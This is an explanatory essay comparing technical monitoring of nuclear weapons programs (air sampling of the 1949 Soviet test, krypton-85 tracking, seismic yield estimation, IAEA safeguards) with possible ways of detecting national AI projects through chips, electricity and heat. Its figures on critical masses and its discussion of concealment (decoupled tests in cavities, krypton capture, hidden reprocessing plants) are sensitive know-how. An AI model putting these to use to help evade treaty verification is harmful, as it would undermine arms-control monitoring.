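# Detecting nuclear weapons programs and detecting AI projects: what technical monitoring can show

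## What a bomb program and an AI project each leave to be observed

Technical monitoring of nuclear programs uses physical traces to find out whether a state is making nuclear weapons, where, and how many it could have. It dates from 1949, when the United States detected radioactive debris from the first Soviet test in air samples. Later methods included seismometers, satellites, chemical analysis of dust and, where governments agreed, inspections. Governments now have reason to ask whether a rival has a large artificial intelligence (AI) project under way and how capable its systems are. Nuclear monitoring is the natural place to look for methods. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), it has more than 50 years of international practice and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements.

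Outside observers usually have to infer a bomb program or an AI project from its signatures, which are observable effects such as a gas, a tremor, heat or a type of building, because they rarely see the bomb or the model itself. Which signatures exist depends on what the work physically requires.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making this material is the hardest part of a weapons program. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides such a program into making the material, building it into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to an aircraft or missile.

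Both routes begin at a uranium mine. A mill concentrates the ore into a powder called yellowcake, and a chemical plant converts it into the compound the next step needs. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. On the uranium route, an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, most often by spinning a uranium gas in centrifuges so that the heavier atoms drift outward. Fuel for ordinary power reactors needs 2 to 5 percent uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) starts at 20 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent.

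The plutonium route can skip enrichment. Operators load natural uranium into a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. They then remove the spent fuel, chop it up, dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium chemically, a step known as reprocessing. A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of thermal power, so a 30-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time makes a little under 10 kg a year (30 × 0.9 × 365 grams).

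That is slightly more than one bomb's worth by the usual measure, the significant quantity, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to plan its inspections of civilian nuclear programs. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded": 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. This amount allows for losses in processing, and a skilled designer could build a bomb with less. *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, corrects the common mistake of treating it as the minimum a bomb needs. The significant quantity also differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The Office of Technology Assessment puts the critical mass of a bare sphere at 11 kg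 for plutonium-239 and 56 kg for uranium-235, and at 5 kg and 15 kg when thick uranium surrounds the sphere and reflects neutrons back into it. Compressing the metal lowers these figures further.

Once they have the material, engineers shape the core and surround it with explosives, electronics and a source of neutrons. Much of this work can go ahead before any fissile material exists, as it did in Iraq, and it gives an observer much less to find. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a competent designer could trust a simple fission weapon without a test explosion, so there may be no test to detect. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material. Baker adds that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

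### From chips to a trained model

A frontier AI project is an attempt to build one of the world's most capable models. It starts with AI chips, which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. "AI compute" means either the calculating capacity of these chips or the number of operations a job uses. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

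The developer, or a company that rents out computing, installs thousands of the chips in a data center and links them with a fast network. The site needs a large and steady supply of electricity. Nearly all of it ends up as heat, which pumps, fans and chillers must remove.

Next, the developer trains the model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters. The chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from what the developer wants, and adjust the parameters slightly. Later rounds use feedback on the model's own answers. Before and between the big training runs, researchers run many smaller experiments to choose data and methods. The end product is a file of these numbers, called the model weights.

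Inference means running the finished model. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but the compute adds up when millions of people use the model or the developer runs thousands of copies in its own laboratory. The same chips in the same building can do training and inference.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find only one useful similarity between producing nuclear weapons and producing advanced AI, which is that both depend on physical inputs. A bomb requires enrichment or reprocessing, and an advanced model requires advanced chips. The similarity does not extend to the products. A shipment of reactors, fuel or centrifuges is fairly easy to notice, but model weights are a file that anyone who has them can copy.

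### What each stage gives off

The nuclear rows in the table below come mainly from the Office of Technology Assessment's survey of signatures. The AI rows have no comparable record of detections to draw on, so they rely only on proposals, including *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

| Project | Stage | What it gives off | Who could see it |
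|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Mining, milling, conversion | Mines, mills, trade in uranium | Satellites, trade analysts |
| Bomb | Enrichment to HEU | Uranium particles; purchases of special steel and magnets; strong heat from older types of plant, little from centrifuges | Inspectors with sampling kits, export-control agencies, satellites in some cases |
| Bomb | Reactor | Steady heat into air or a river | Infrared satellites, inspectors |
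| Bomb | Reprocessing | Radioactive gases such as krypton-85; acids and solvents | Air samplers, inspectors |
| Bomb | Design and assembly | Explosive trials, purchases of precision machine tools | Observers at close range, export-control agencies |
| Bomb | Test, if there is one | Shock waves, radioactive gas, a flash if above ground | Seismic stations, air samplers, satellites |
| AI | Buying chips | Orders, shipments, payments | Chip makers, dealers, export-control agencies |
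| AI | Data center, power and cooling | Construction, power lines, cooling equipment | Satellites, equipment suppliers, the electric utility |
| AI | Experiments and training runs | Electricity use, heat, network traffic | The utility, infrared satellites, signals intelligence |
| AI | Model weights | Almost nothing | People with access to the developer's systems |
| AI | Inference | Electricity use and heat; a public service, if the developer offers one | The utility, infrared satellites, users |

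Several traces of a bomb program come almost only from nuclear work, such as enriched uranium in the dust near a building. An AI project's electricity use, heat and large buildings are harder to attribute because many other activities produce them too. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a steady 10-megawatt load. The utility will see it, but the researchers Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than that, and the true number is probably higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellites as ready to use for spotting data centers, chip factories and power plants under construction, but unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others.

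### Four separate questions

Monitoring can aim to establish whether a project exists, where it is, what it is for, or how far along it is. Discussions of monitoring often fail to separate these questions, although a method that works well for one can be useless for another.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that Iraq and South Africa had hidden the size and details of their weapons programs, but not every sign that the programs existed. Suspicious purchases, or physicists who suddenly stop publishing, can suggest that a program exists without showing where it is. It is often easy to learn that an AI project exists, because companies announce their models, but it is harder when a government or company keeps the project secret.

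The Office of Technology Assessment called heat a "nonspecific signature", most useful for following when a known facility starts up and shuts down. Temperature alone doesn't show what a building is for, but an observer who already knows can learn a good deal from it.

The line between civil and military nuclear work is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They describe reprocessing as having no peaceful use, but several countries reprocess fuel from civilian reactors, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that many commercial enrichment plants, if reconfigured, could make highly enriched uranium for hundreds of weapons a year. Still, power reactors mostly run on low-enriched uranium, so a high enrichment level is evidence about intent. Measuring a data center's electricity provides no similar evidence, and Klyman and Piliero see no line between civil and military work in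 AI, where a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Nuclear monitoring has its greatest advantage over AI monitoring in measuring progress, because nuclear material can be weighed. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal parts for a bomb: 7 to 10 days from plutonium or HEU metal, one to three weeks from their pure compounds, one to three months from irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months from uranium below 20 percent enrichment. These estimates assume that the factories are ready and that the non-nuclear components already work. AI has no comparable set of stages. The compute used to train a model is a rough guide to its ability, but finding out what the model can do requires running it. Its effects on society may not reveal that ability either. *Verifying International Agreements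 on AI* (2025) points out that a developer could delay those effects by keeping a system for internal use, such as AI research.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is an alarm about a project that doesn't exist. A false negative is a real project that the observer misses.

Bright burning streamers at an explosives range can come from a test of bomb components that uses natural uranium in place of highly enriched uranium. They can also come from antitank ammunition, which uses uranium-238 because it is dense, so an observer who reported a bomb program on that evidence alone might raise a false alarm. Similarly, a new building with heavy cooling and a constant power load could be mistaken for an AI project when it hosts ordinary business software. At smaller loads, hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses can also look like AI projects.

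The standard example of a false negative is Tarmiya, the main site of Iraq's program to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. It had no security fence of its own because it stood inside a large military zone, and no visible electricity supply because its power came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away. Inspectors did not confirm what it was until the summer of 1991, after the Gulf War. Hypothetically, an AI project could hide in a similar way by putting its chips in a concealed room of a known data center.

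Searching many sites produces many false alarms. If one of 1,000 data centers houses a secret AI project and a sensor wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, the search will produce about 50 false alarms and at most one hit. Such a sensor can still strengthen a suspicion raised by other evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* describes specialized sensors that detect physical emissions as useful for confirming a suspect site but not for searching for one.

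### Watching, inspecting and checking a declaration

A state can use its own satellites, seismometers, air samplers and radar to monitor another state without entering its territory or needing its consent. Diplomats call these tools national technical means. The earliest nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union provided for no other kind of monitoring. Some treaties make this monitoring easier by forbidding each side to jam satellites or hide mobile missiles under nets.

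Inspection needs consent. In return it gets people and instruments into the building, where they can count, weigh and take samples.

Checking a declaration means comparing a state's account with other evidence. IAEA safeguards combine this comparison with inspection. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, check the plant's records, and leave seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit. Baker argues that even a false declaration is useful because it forces a state to tell detailed lies. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration.

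Everything in a declaration can be true and the declaration can still be incomplete. For a long time, safeguards inspectors mainly checked that what states declared was true. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that the treaty gave inspectors no "hunting license" for undeclared sites, and North Korea had just refused the IAEA's first request for a special inspection. The discoveries in Iraq pushed the agency to change, and since 1997 it has offered states an Additional Protocol, a further agreement under which they report more and give inspectors access to more places.

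Safeguards are also little help to an observer whose rival already has the bomb, because they don't cover the weapons programs of the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty. In those states, the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered only material "in selected facilities", as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

No treaty yet requires a state to declare its AI data centers or training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines how such a declaration could be checked using records from equipment suppliers, cameras inside data centers, aerial images, and inspections of suspect sites. Most of these methods need consent. Even electricity monitoring normally depends on the utility's cooperation, though *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests getting the grid data by espionage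 instead.

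## Air sampling, from the first Soviet test to plutonium plants

Air sampling doesn't require the monitored country's consent, because wind carries the evidence across the border. When an atom of uranium or plutonium splits, it leaves lighter atoms called fission products. Most of these are radioactive, and some can drift around the world. Toward the end of the Second World War, American planes sampled the air over Germany for one of them, radioactive xenon. Air sampling had its first great success in September 1949, when paper filters on American weather planes caught debris from a Soviet test that intelligence analysts had thought was still years away.

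### Preparing for a test

In the spring of 1947 Lewis Strauss, who had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked what the armed forces were doing to detect a foreign atomic test and learned that they were doing nothing. He kept pressing, and in September General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army chief of staff, gave the Army Air Forces the job of detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. According to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, an interim detection network was running routinely by the spring of 1949.

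Sound, tremors or debris might reveal a distant explosion. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that the debris from a high burst would be particles too few and too small to catch. In December 1947 a panel he chaired expressed "grave doubts" about the whole enterprise. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* describes how Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a start-up called Tracerlab, worked out in March 1948 that the vaporized bomb would condense as it cooled and form particles large enough to collect. American tests in the Pacific that spring proved him right. Filters thousands of miles away picked up enough debris to analyze, including tiny metal spheres, while the seismic and acoustic methods did poorly.

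The Air Force then fitted filters to B-29 weather planes that flew regular routes from Alaska. Every three hours the crew depressurized the plane and put in a fresh sheet of filter paper, without knowing what it was for. From August 1949 onward, a filter triggered an alert if it produced more than 50 counts a minute on a radiation counter, according to Northrup and Rock's secret history of the detection, written for the CIA's in-house journal in 1966. The network had 111 alerts before the Soviet test, which analysts traced to natural causes such as volcanoes and earthquakes. For a time, some of the planes were still contaminated from American tests, which complicated the readings.

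### Alert 112

On 3 September 1949 a B-29 flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska. One of its filters, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts a minute, and a second gave 153. The Air Force sent the second filter to Tracerlab's laboratory in California. Technicians in Alaska kept measuring the first, and its rate of decay pointed more and more clearly to fresh fission products.

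By 16 September, 92 special missions had searched the air from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. They brought back more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. When forecasters saw that the contaminated air was heading for Britain, Truman allowed the Air Force to tell the British, whose own planes then found the debris north of Scotland. Burr notes that the next routine British flight was not due until 14 September and might have come too late.

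At this stage, a bomb was only one of several possible explanations. *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (Lynch, 2019) describes the memo that the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave Truman on 9 September. It listed an atomic explosion in Asia first. The other possibilities were a volcano that had erupted in northern Japan a week earlier, radioactive gas from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant.

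The Navy had meanwhile been collecting rain, which washes particles out of a large volume of air. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that their group at the Naval Research Laboratory noticed in 1948 that its radiation detector gave higher readings whenever it rained. To concentrate the particles, the chemists used a method from Washington's waterworks, adding aluminum sulfate to form flakes that drag fine particles to the bottom of the tank. They needed clean roofs to collect the water because the laboratory's own roof was leaching fallout from American tests. By April 1949 they had aluminum roofs of 1,000 square feet in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska.

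Rain at Kodiak became radioactive in the week of 6 September. The best rain samples gave tens of thousands of counts a minute, while a piece of filter paper from the Air Force gave only a few. The Navy had asked for $80,000 to build its rain-collection network, and the Air Force wanted $32 million for its flights. But the Navy's method required rain to fall in the right place, whereas aircraft could collect samples without it.

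The Navy's rain samples also served as a check on Tracerlab's analysis of the Air Force's filter paper, because the Navy had collected them in a different way and analyzed them separately. Los Alamos analyzed some of the filter paper and agreed with Tracerlab, but the head of the Los Alamos radiochemistry group had earlier helped Tracerlab develop its methods, so the two labs could have made the same mistake.

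A panel that included Oppenheimer and was led by Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, reviewed this evidence. The panel found the data consistent with a bomb and judged other explanations unlikely. On 23 September officials met at the White House to discuss whether to wait a few days for more chemical analysis before making an announcement. The discussion ended when a telephone call warned them that a rumor of the test would be public within the hour. Truman then announced that the United States had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union.

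The program had nearly lost its funding that same month. Northrup and Rock report that a Pentagon board ordered a stop to spending on detection research by 16 September, while the samples were still coming in. The board's chairman had to be persuaded to reverse the order.

### How fission products date an explosion

Physicists can measure what share of fissions yields each fission product, so they know the proportions in which a bomb creates them. Each product then decays with its own half-life, the time in which half of its atoms disappear. The ratio between a short-lived product and a long-lived one therefore falls at a known rate and works as a clock. If R₀ is the ratio at the moment of fission and R is the ratio in the sample, the age of the debris is

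t = ln(R₀/R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

where λ is the decay constant of each product, equal to 0.693 divided by its half-life.

Barium-140 has a half-life of 12.8 days and zirconium-95 has a half-life of 64 days, so the ratio of barium to zirconium halves every 16 days. In debris from the 29 August test, it would have fallen to half its starting value by 14 September. A 10 percent error in the ratio shifts the estimated date of the explosion by about two days. With molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of only 2.75 days, the same error shifts the date by less than half a day, but 97 percent of the molybdenum has decayed after two weeks.

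Chemical separation can distort a date calculated from the ratio of two isotopes. Barium-140 starts as a gas, xenon-140, and in the few seconds before the gas decays, it can separate from the zirconium in the cloud. Two isotopes of the same element, such as cerium-141 and cerium-144, are much harder to separate, but their ratio changes more slowly and gives a less precise date. Using several pairs of isotopes guards against such errors.

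Comparing the ages from different pairs also shows whether the debris came from a bomb. A bomb makes all its fission products in about a millionth of a second, so every pair should give the same age. A reactor makes them for as long as it runs. The short-lived ones decay almost as fast as they form, while the long-lived ones build up, so each pair gives a different age. The table gives the ages for a hypothetical reactor that ran steadily for 100 days and then burst, with a sample taken at that moment.

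| Pair of fission products | Ratio halves every | Apparent age of bomb debris at the explosion | Apparent age of reactor debris at the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molybdenum-99 and zirconium-95 | 2.9 days | 0 | 11 days |
| Barium-140 and zirconium-95 | 16 days | 0 | 28 days |
| Cerium-141 and cerium-144 | 37 days | 0 | 40 days |

Tracerlab dissolved the filters, separated the elements and calculated what it called their "radioactive birthdays". The birthdays agreed, which was evidence against a reactor accident. Later, the Navy's chemists extracted a trace of plutonium from the Kodiak rain, and its mix of isotopes also matched an explosion. The debris showed that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a shell of ordinary uranium, like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

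Invention & Technology reports that Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, which was only an hour off. That precision was probably partly luck, and a few days either way is a fairer measure of the method's accuracy in 1949. The Air Force's own report gave a range from 27 to 30 August, the Navy said only that the fission was probably no earlier than 24 August, and Los Alamos put the age of its samples at a month or less.

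By tracing the winds backward from where the air samples were collected, meteorologists could place the first Soviet test in Asia but not at a particular site. The sound recordings had seemed useless at first, but analysts who re-examined them found weak signals at two stations. Burr reports that these signals apparently located the explosion to within 100 miles.

The chemists could also make mistakes. Burr's *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* describes a preliminary analysis of the second Soviet test, in 1951, that got the date wrong by a day and missed the uranium-235 in the bomb. Air sampling works only if debris reaches the air. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, and Soviet and American testing moved underground. Rock traps most of the evidence from underground tests, though xenon sometimes leaks out, as it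 did after some of North Korea's tests.

### The forecasts

In July 1948 Hillenkoetter told Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953 and that mid-1950 was only remotely possible. An interagency estimate in July 1949, six weeks before the test, kept mid-1953 as the most probable date. On the evening of alert 112, a chart in the Air Force's analysis center still showed 1951 as the earliest possible year. CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate in a paper dated 20 September, after the bomb had exploded and Bush's panel had reached its verdict.

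Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the error was only "a few months", which is true of the earliest date in his estimate. The date he had called most probable was off by almost four years, and one senator described the error as a "very bad mis-estimate".

Burr gives several reasons for the failure. Soviet security was extremely tight, and the CIA's analysts cared more about Soviet intentions than about nuclear science. They ignored a report from the agency's own agents that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were producing distilled calcium, which is used to make uranium metal. They also did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American bomb project. That information saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

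Forecasting a Soviet bomb required guesses about mines, factories and scientists that nobody in Washington could see. Air sampling could detect a test without those guesses, but only after the bomb had exploded. A government that hoped to prevent or prepare for a Soviet bomb needed the information years earlier, while the plutonium was still being made. American and British scientists were already looking for a way to measure plutonium production.

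### Krypton-85 and the plutonium account

Reactor fuel holds most of its fission products as long as its metal casing stays intact. Reprocessing breaks the casing and dissolves the fuel, which lets the gases escape. Filters stop most of the other fission products, but krypton-85 gets through because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything. Rain doesn't wash it out of the air, and its half-life of 10.8 years is long enough for it to spread through the whole atmosphere before much of it decays.

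A short calculation shows how much of it comes with each kilogram of plutonium:

1. At about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, a kilogram takes 1,000 megawatt-days, or 8.6 × 10¹³ joules.
2. One fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so the reactor needs 2.7 × 10²⁴ fissions.
3. About 0.28 percent of uranium-235 fissions end in krypton-85, which gives 7.6 × 10²¹ atoms, or roughly one gram.
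4. With a half-life of 10.8 years, a fraction of 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ of these atoms decays each second. The activity is therefore about 1.5 × 10¹³ becquerels (decays per second), or 15 terabecquerels (TBq).

Published figures are close to this. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) gives 17 TBq per kilogram of plutonium for lightly used fuel from a heavy-water reactor, a type suited to making weapon-grade plutonium. It also cites an IAEA figure of 110 TBq for a significant quantity of 8 kg, or about 14 TBq per kilogram, for fuel from another type of reactor after a year of cooling. Fuel from an ordinary power reactor contains at least 32 TBq per kilogram when it leaves the reactor. This fuel stays in the reactor longer, and some of its plutonium also splits, so more fissions have occurred for each kilogram of plutonium that remains.

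From the 1940s, American and British intelligence used krypton-85 to estimate Soviet plutonium production. In 1949 the Hanford plant released krypton as a trial. Later, British Canberra bombers flew secretly over Soviet territory and compressed air into bottles, which British laboratories analyzed. The bombers usually flew above 6 km, partly for safety and partly so that a recent release nearby wouldn't distort the sample. Krypton takes about a week to rise that high and is well mixed by then. American U-2 planes continued the work in the 1960s, and the United States installed refrigerator-sized air samplers in some of its embassies.

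Analysts estimated plutonium production by taking the total amount of krypton-85 in the atmosphere, correcting it for decay, subtracting the share from American plants and dividing the rest by the amount released per kilogram of plutonium. Independent American scientists did the same in the 1980s with published measurements. Because krypton-85 lasts so long, they could work out production from decades earlier.

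Subtraction magnifies errors, however. If American plants account for 70 percent of the krypton and Soviet plants for 30 percent, an error of 5 percent in the total becomes an error of about 17 percent in the Soviet figure. Analysts also had to subtract the krypton from other countries' plants, and Burr finds that officials were already worrying about this in 1951. Outsiders cannot easily judge how accurate the official results were, because the CIA withheld its estimates of the Soviet stockpile when it released related records.

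### Finding a small plant today

Civilian reprocessing has since released large amounts of krypton-85 into the air. By Schoeppner's figures, the world's plants were treating about 2,000 tons of spent fuel a year. Around 1 percent of that was plutonium, which comes to about 20,000 kg a year, or 2,500 significant quantities (roughly one bomb's worth each). If the fuel has cooled for ten years, each kilogram of its plutonium comes with about as much krypton-85 as a kilogram of fresh weapon-grade plutonium. A secret plant that makes one bomb's worth a year would then add about 0.04 percent to these emissions.

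A plant of this size could still stand out close by, where its plume has not yet dispersed. It releases about 4 million becquerels a second on average. If a wind of 5 meters a second has spread the plume over a width of 20 km and a height of 1 km, the plume adds 0.04 becquerels per cubic meter to the air. The background in the northern hemisphere is roughly 1.5 becquerels per cubic meter, and it fluctuates whenever a plume from one of the big civilian plants passes.

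Weekly air samples taken around the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant in Germany between 1985 and 1988 indicate roughly how far away a much larger operation could be detected. If the plant had been separating 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a week, enough for about 50 bombs a year, the samples would have revealed it 80 to 90 percent of the time from less than 1 km away, 70 percent at 5 km, 40 percent at 39 km and 15 percent at 130 km. *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* (2008) found that the detection rate depends mostly on the weather.

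These distances are enough to monitor a plant whose location is known. Schoeppner calculates that two or three stations downwind of Israel's plant at Dimona, or of North Korea's at Yongbyon, could verify that it had shut down. They could not measure how much plutonium a working plant was making, because the wind and the timing of the plant's releases vary too much. In the 1990s, Russian intelligence reportedly placed American-supplied equipment in its embassy in Pyongyang to monitor Yongbyon. Schoeppner notes the common assumption that the equipment measured krypton.

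Searching a whole country for an unknown plant is much harder. A dense network of fixed stations would cost too much, so Schoeppner proposes taking samples at random places. For an area of 10 million square kilometers, about the size of China, he estimates that 50 samples a day would reveal a substantial program with 90 percent certainty before it had separated enough plutonium for a bomb. A plant that makes only one or two bombs' worth a year would go undetected about half the time, and finding it with 90 percent certainty would take about 150 samples. Faster instruments would reduce the workload. Chromatography Online's *Revolutionizing Atmospheric Monitoring* describes an analysis that needs 3 liters of air and an hour and a half, where the older method took 10 cubic meters and a week. Faster analysis doesn't lower the background, which will decline only if civilian reprocessing stops.

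The owner of a secret plant could also try to capture the krypton. Experimental systems that chill the exhaust until the krypton condenses can capture 99 percent or more. Schoeppner doubts that a secret plant could rely on one, since no reprocessing plant is believed to use such equipment routinely and a failure could release all the stored gas at once. Still, capturing the krypton may be worthwhile for a state that has few other traces to hide. A small reprocessing plant, for example, can fit inside a converted dairy or oil works and would look like one from above.

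An AI training run releases heat, as any busy data center does, but no substance that only AI produces. The Air Force could tolerate 111 false alarms because a laboratory could test each suspicious filter and determine whether it held debris from a nuclear test. No comparable test can show whether heat came from AI training. Heat also doesn't build up in the air as krypton does, so nobody can sample the atmosphere years later to estimate how much computing a rival has done.

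## Seismic and other sensors for nuclear explosions

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. The United States and the Soviet Union had first discussed banning those too, but they could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). After the treaty, most evidence of new tests came through the ground. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, vibrations that instruments can pick up thousands of kilometers away. They also pick up earthquakes and mine blasts, so seismologists have to work out where each event happened, whether it was a bomb and how big it was.

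### Locating an event

P waves compress and stretch the rock and arrive first. S waves shake the rock sideways and are slower. Both are body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel along the outside and usually arrive last.

The delay between the P and S waves gives a rough distance to the source. Just below the Earth's crust, P waves travel at about 8 km a second and S waves at about 4.6, so each second of delay adds nearly 11 km. One station's distance gives a circle on the map, and circles from three stations cross at a single place. In practice, a computer finds the latitude, longitude, depth and starting time that best fit the arrival times at every station.

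Some stations are arrays, clusters of linked seismometers that can measure the direction a wave came from. Mykkeltveit (1994) lists array readings for a Chinese test at Lop Nur on 10 June 1994. The P wave reached Apatity in northwestern Russia first, northern Norway 25 seconds later and Germany 70 seconds after that. All the arrival times were within 0.6 seconds of the prediction, but some of the directions were off by as much as 17 degrees. A location based on one array's direction reading is therefore much less certain than one based on arrival times at many stations.

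### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Analysts can identify many earthquakes by their depth. Nobody can dig a test shaft 10 km deep, so an event at 30 km is natural. Depth doesn't distinguish shallow earthquakes from explosions, and the depth of a small event is hard to measure without stations nearby.

The direction in which the ground first moves also helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first P wave should push the ground up at every station, whereas a fault slip moves it up at some stations and down at others. Background noise often hides this first movement in a weak signal.

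For larger events, seismologists compare body waves with surface waves. An explosion acts on a small volume of rock for a fraction of a second, while an earthquake moves a longer stretch of fault more slowly and makes stronger surface waves. An explosion's surface-wave magnitude is typically at least one unit below its body-wave magnitude, a bigger gap than most earthquakes show. Some of North Korea's tests came close to the earthquake range on this measure.

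Small events make surface waves too weak to measure, so the best remaining test is the ratio of P to S waves at stations within about 2,000 km. Explosions produce mostly P waves, while earthquakes produce strong S waves because faults slide. The ratio also depends on the rock the waves pass through, so seismologists prefer to compare a suspect event with known earthquakes and explosions from the same area. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) did this in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* for a magnitude 4.8 event close to the Chinese test site and found that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past tests.

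In 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. The earthquake had struck beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the test site.

### From magnitude to yield

Yield is the energy of an explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. For a bomb buried in hard rock, the body-wave magnitude (mb) is roughly

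mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Magnitude is itself logarithmic: one unit means waves ten times larger.

| Explosion | Calculation | mb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton in hard rock | 4.45 + 0.75 × 0 | 4.45 |
| 150 kilotons in hard rock | 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 | 6.1 |
| 1 kiloton in a cavity that makes the waves 70 times smaller | 4.45 − log₁₀(70) | 2.6 |

The last row describes a muffled test, which specialists call "decoupled". A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and melts what surrounds it. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and pushes on them much more gently. The United States tried this in 1966, when it set off 380 tons in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome, and the waves were about 70 times smaller than usual. (Some analysts divide the yield by 70 instead of the wave size, which gives a magnitude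 of 3.1.)

Muffling an explosion of about 1 kiloton enough to hide it requires a cavity some 20 meters in radius, according to Kitov (2026) in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. The testing state has to remove about 33,500 cubic meters of rock and dispose of it unseen. A long tunnel is easier to dig but reduces the waves only 5- to 10-fold. Kitov adds that gas can seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test, so thick salt is the safest place to hide one.

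The constant of 4.45 suits the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the rock deep underground is cold and rigid and transmits seismic waves well. Under Nevada, where the United States tested, the deep rock is hotter and absorbs more of the waves' energy, so the same bomb produces a magnitude roughly 0.35 lower there than in Kazakhstan. Dry, porous rock around the bomb lowers the magnitude further.

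This difference caused a long dispute about Soviet cheating. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. By the formula, a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test had a magnitude of 6.1, but an analyst who used the Nevada constant would have calculated about 440 kilotons. American agencies did correct for the difference, though many academic seismologists thought they corrected too little. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and the treaty sat unratified in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", as Michael Krepon wrote in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*

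In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure one test at each site. The scientists ran a cable down a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. They calculated the yield from the speed of the crushing, which required no assumptions about distant rock. The results supported the academics' larger correction, under which the Soviet tests were broadly consistent with the limit. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

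Even with the right constant, an error of 0.2 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 1.8, so a single reading of 200 kilotons could not have proved a violation. This is only slightly better than the factor of two that American officials quoted to the Canadians in 1957, in a document that Burr published.

### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System, which will have 337 facilities when it is complete. According to the CTBTO (2026), 307 were certified and operating in February 2026. The full plan has four kinds of sensor:

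- **Seismic:** 170 stations record waves in the ground.
- **Hydroacoustic:** 11 stations listen for explosions in the sea. So few are enough because sound can cross a whole ocean.
- **Infrasound:** 60 stations measure sound too low for people to hear, mainly from explosions in the air.
- **Radionuclide:** 80 stations collect radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to measure xenon gas. Sixteen laboratories analyze samples.

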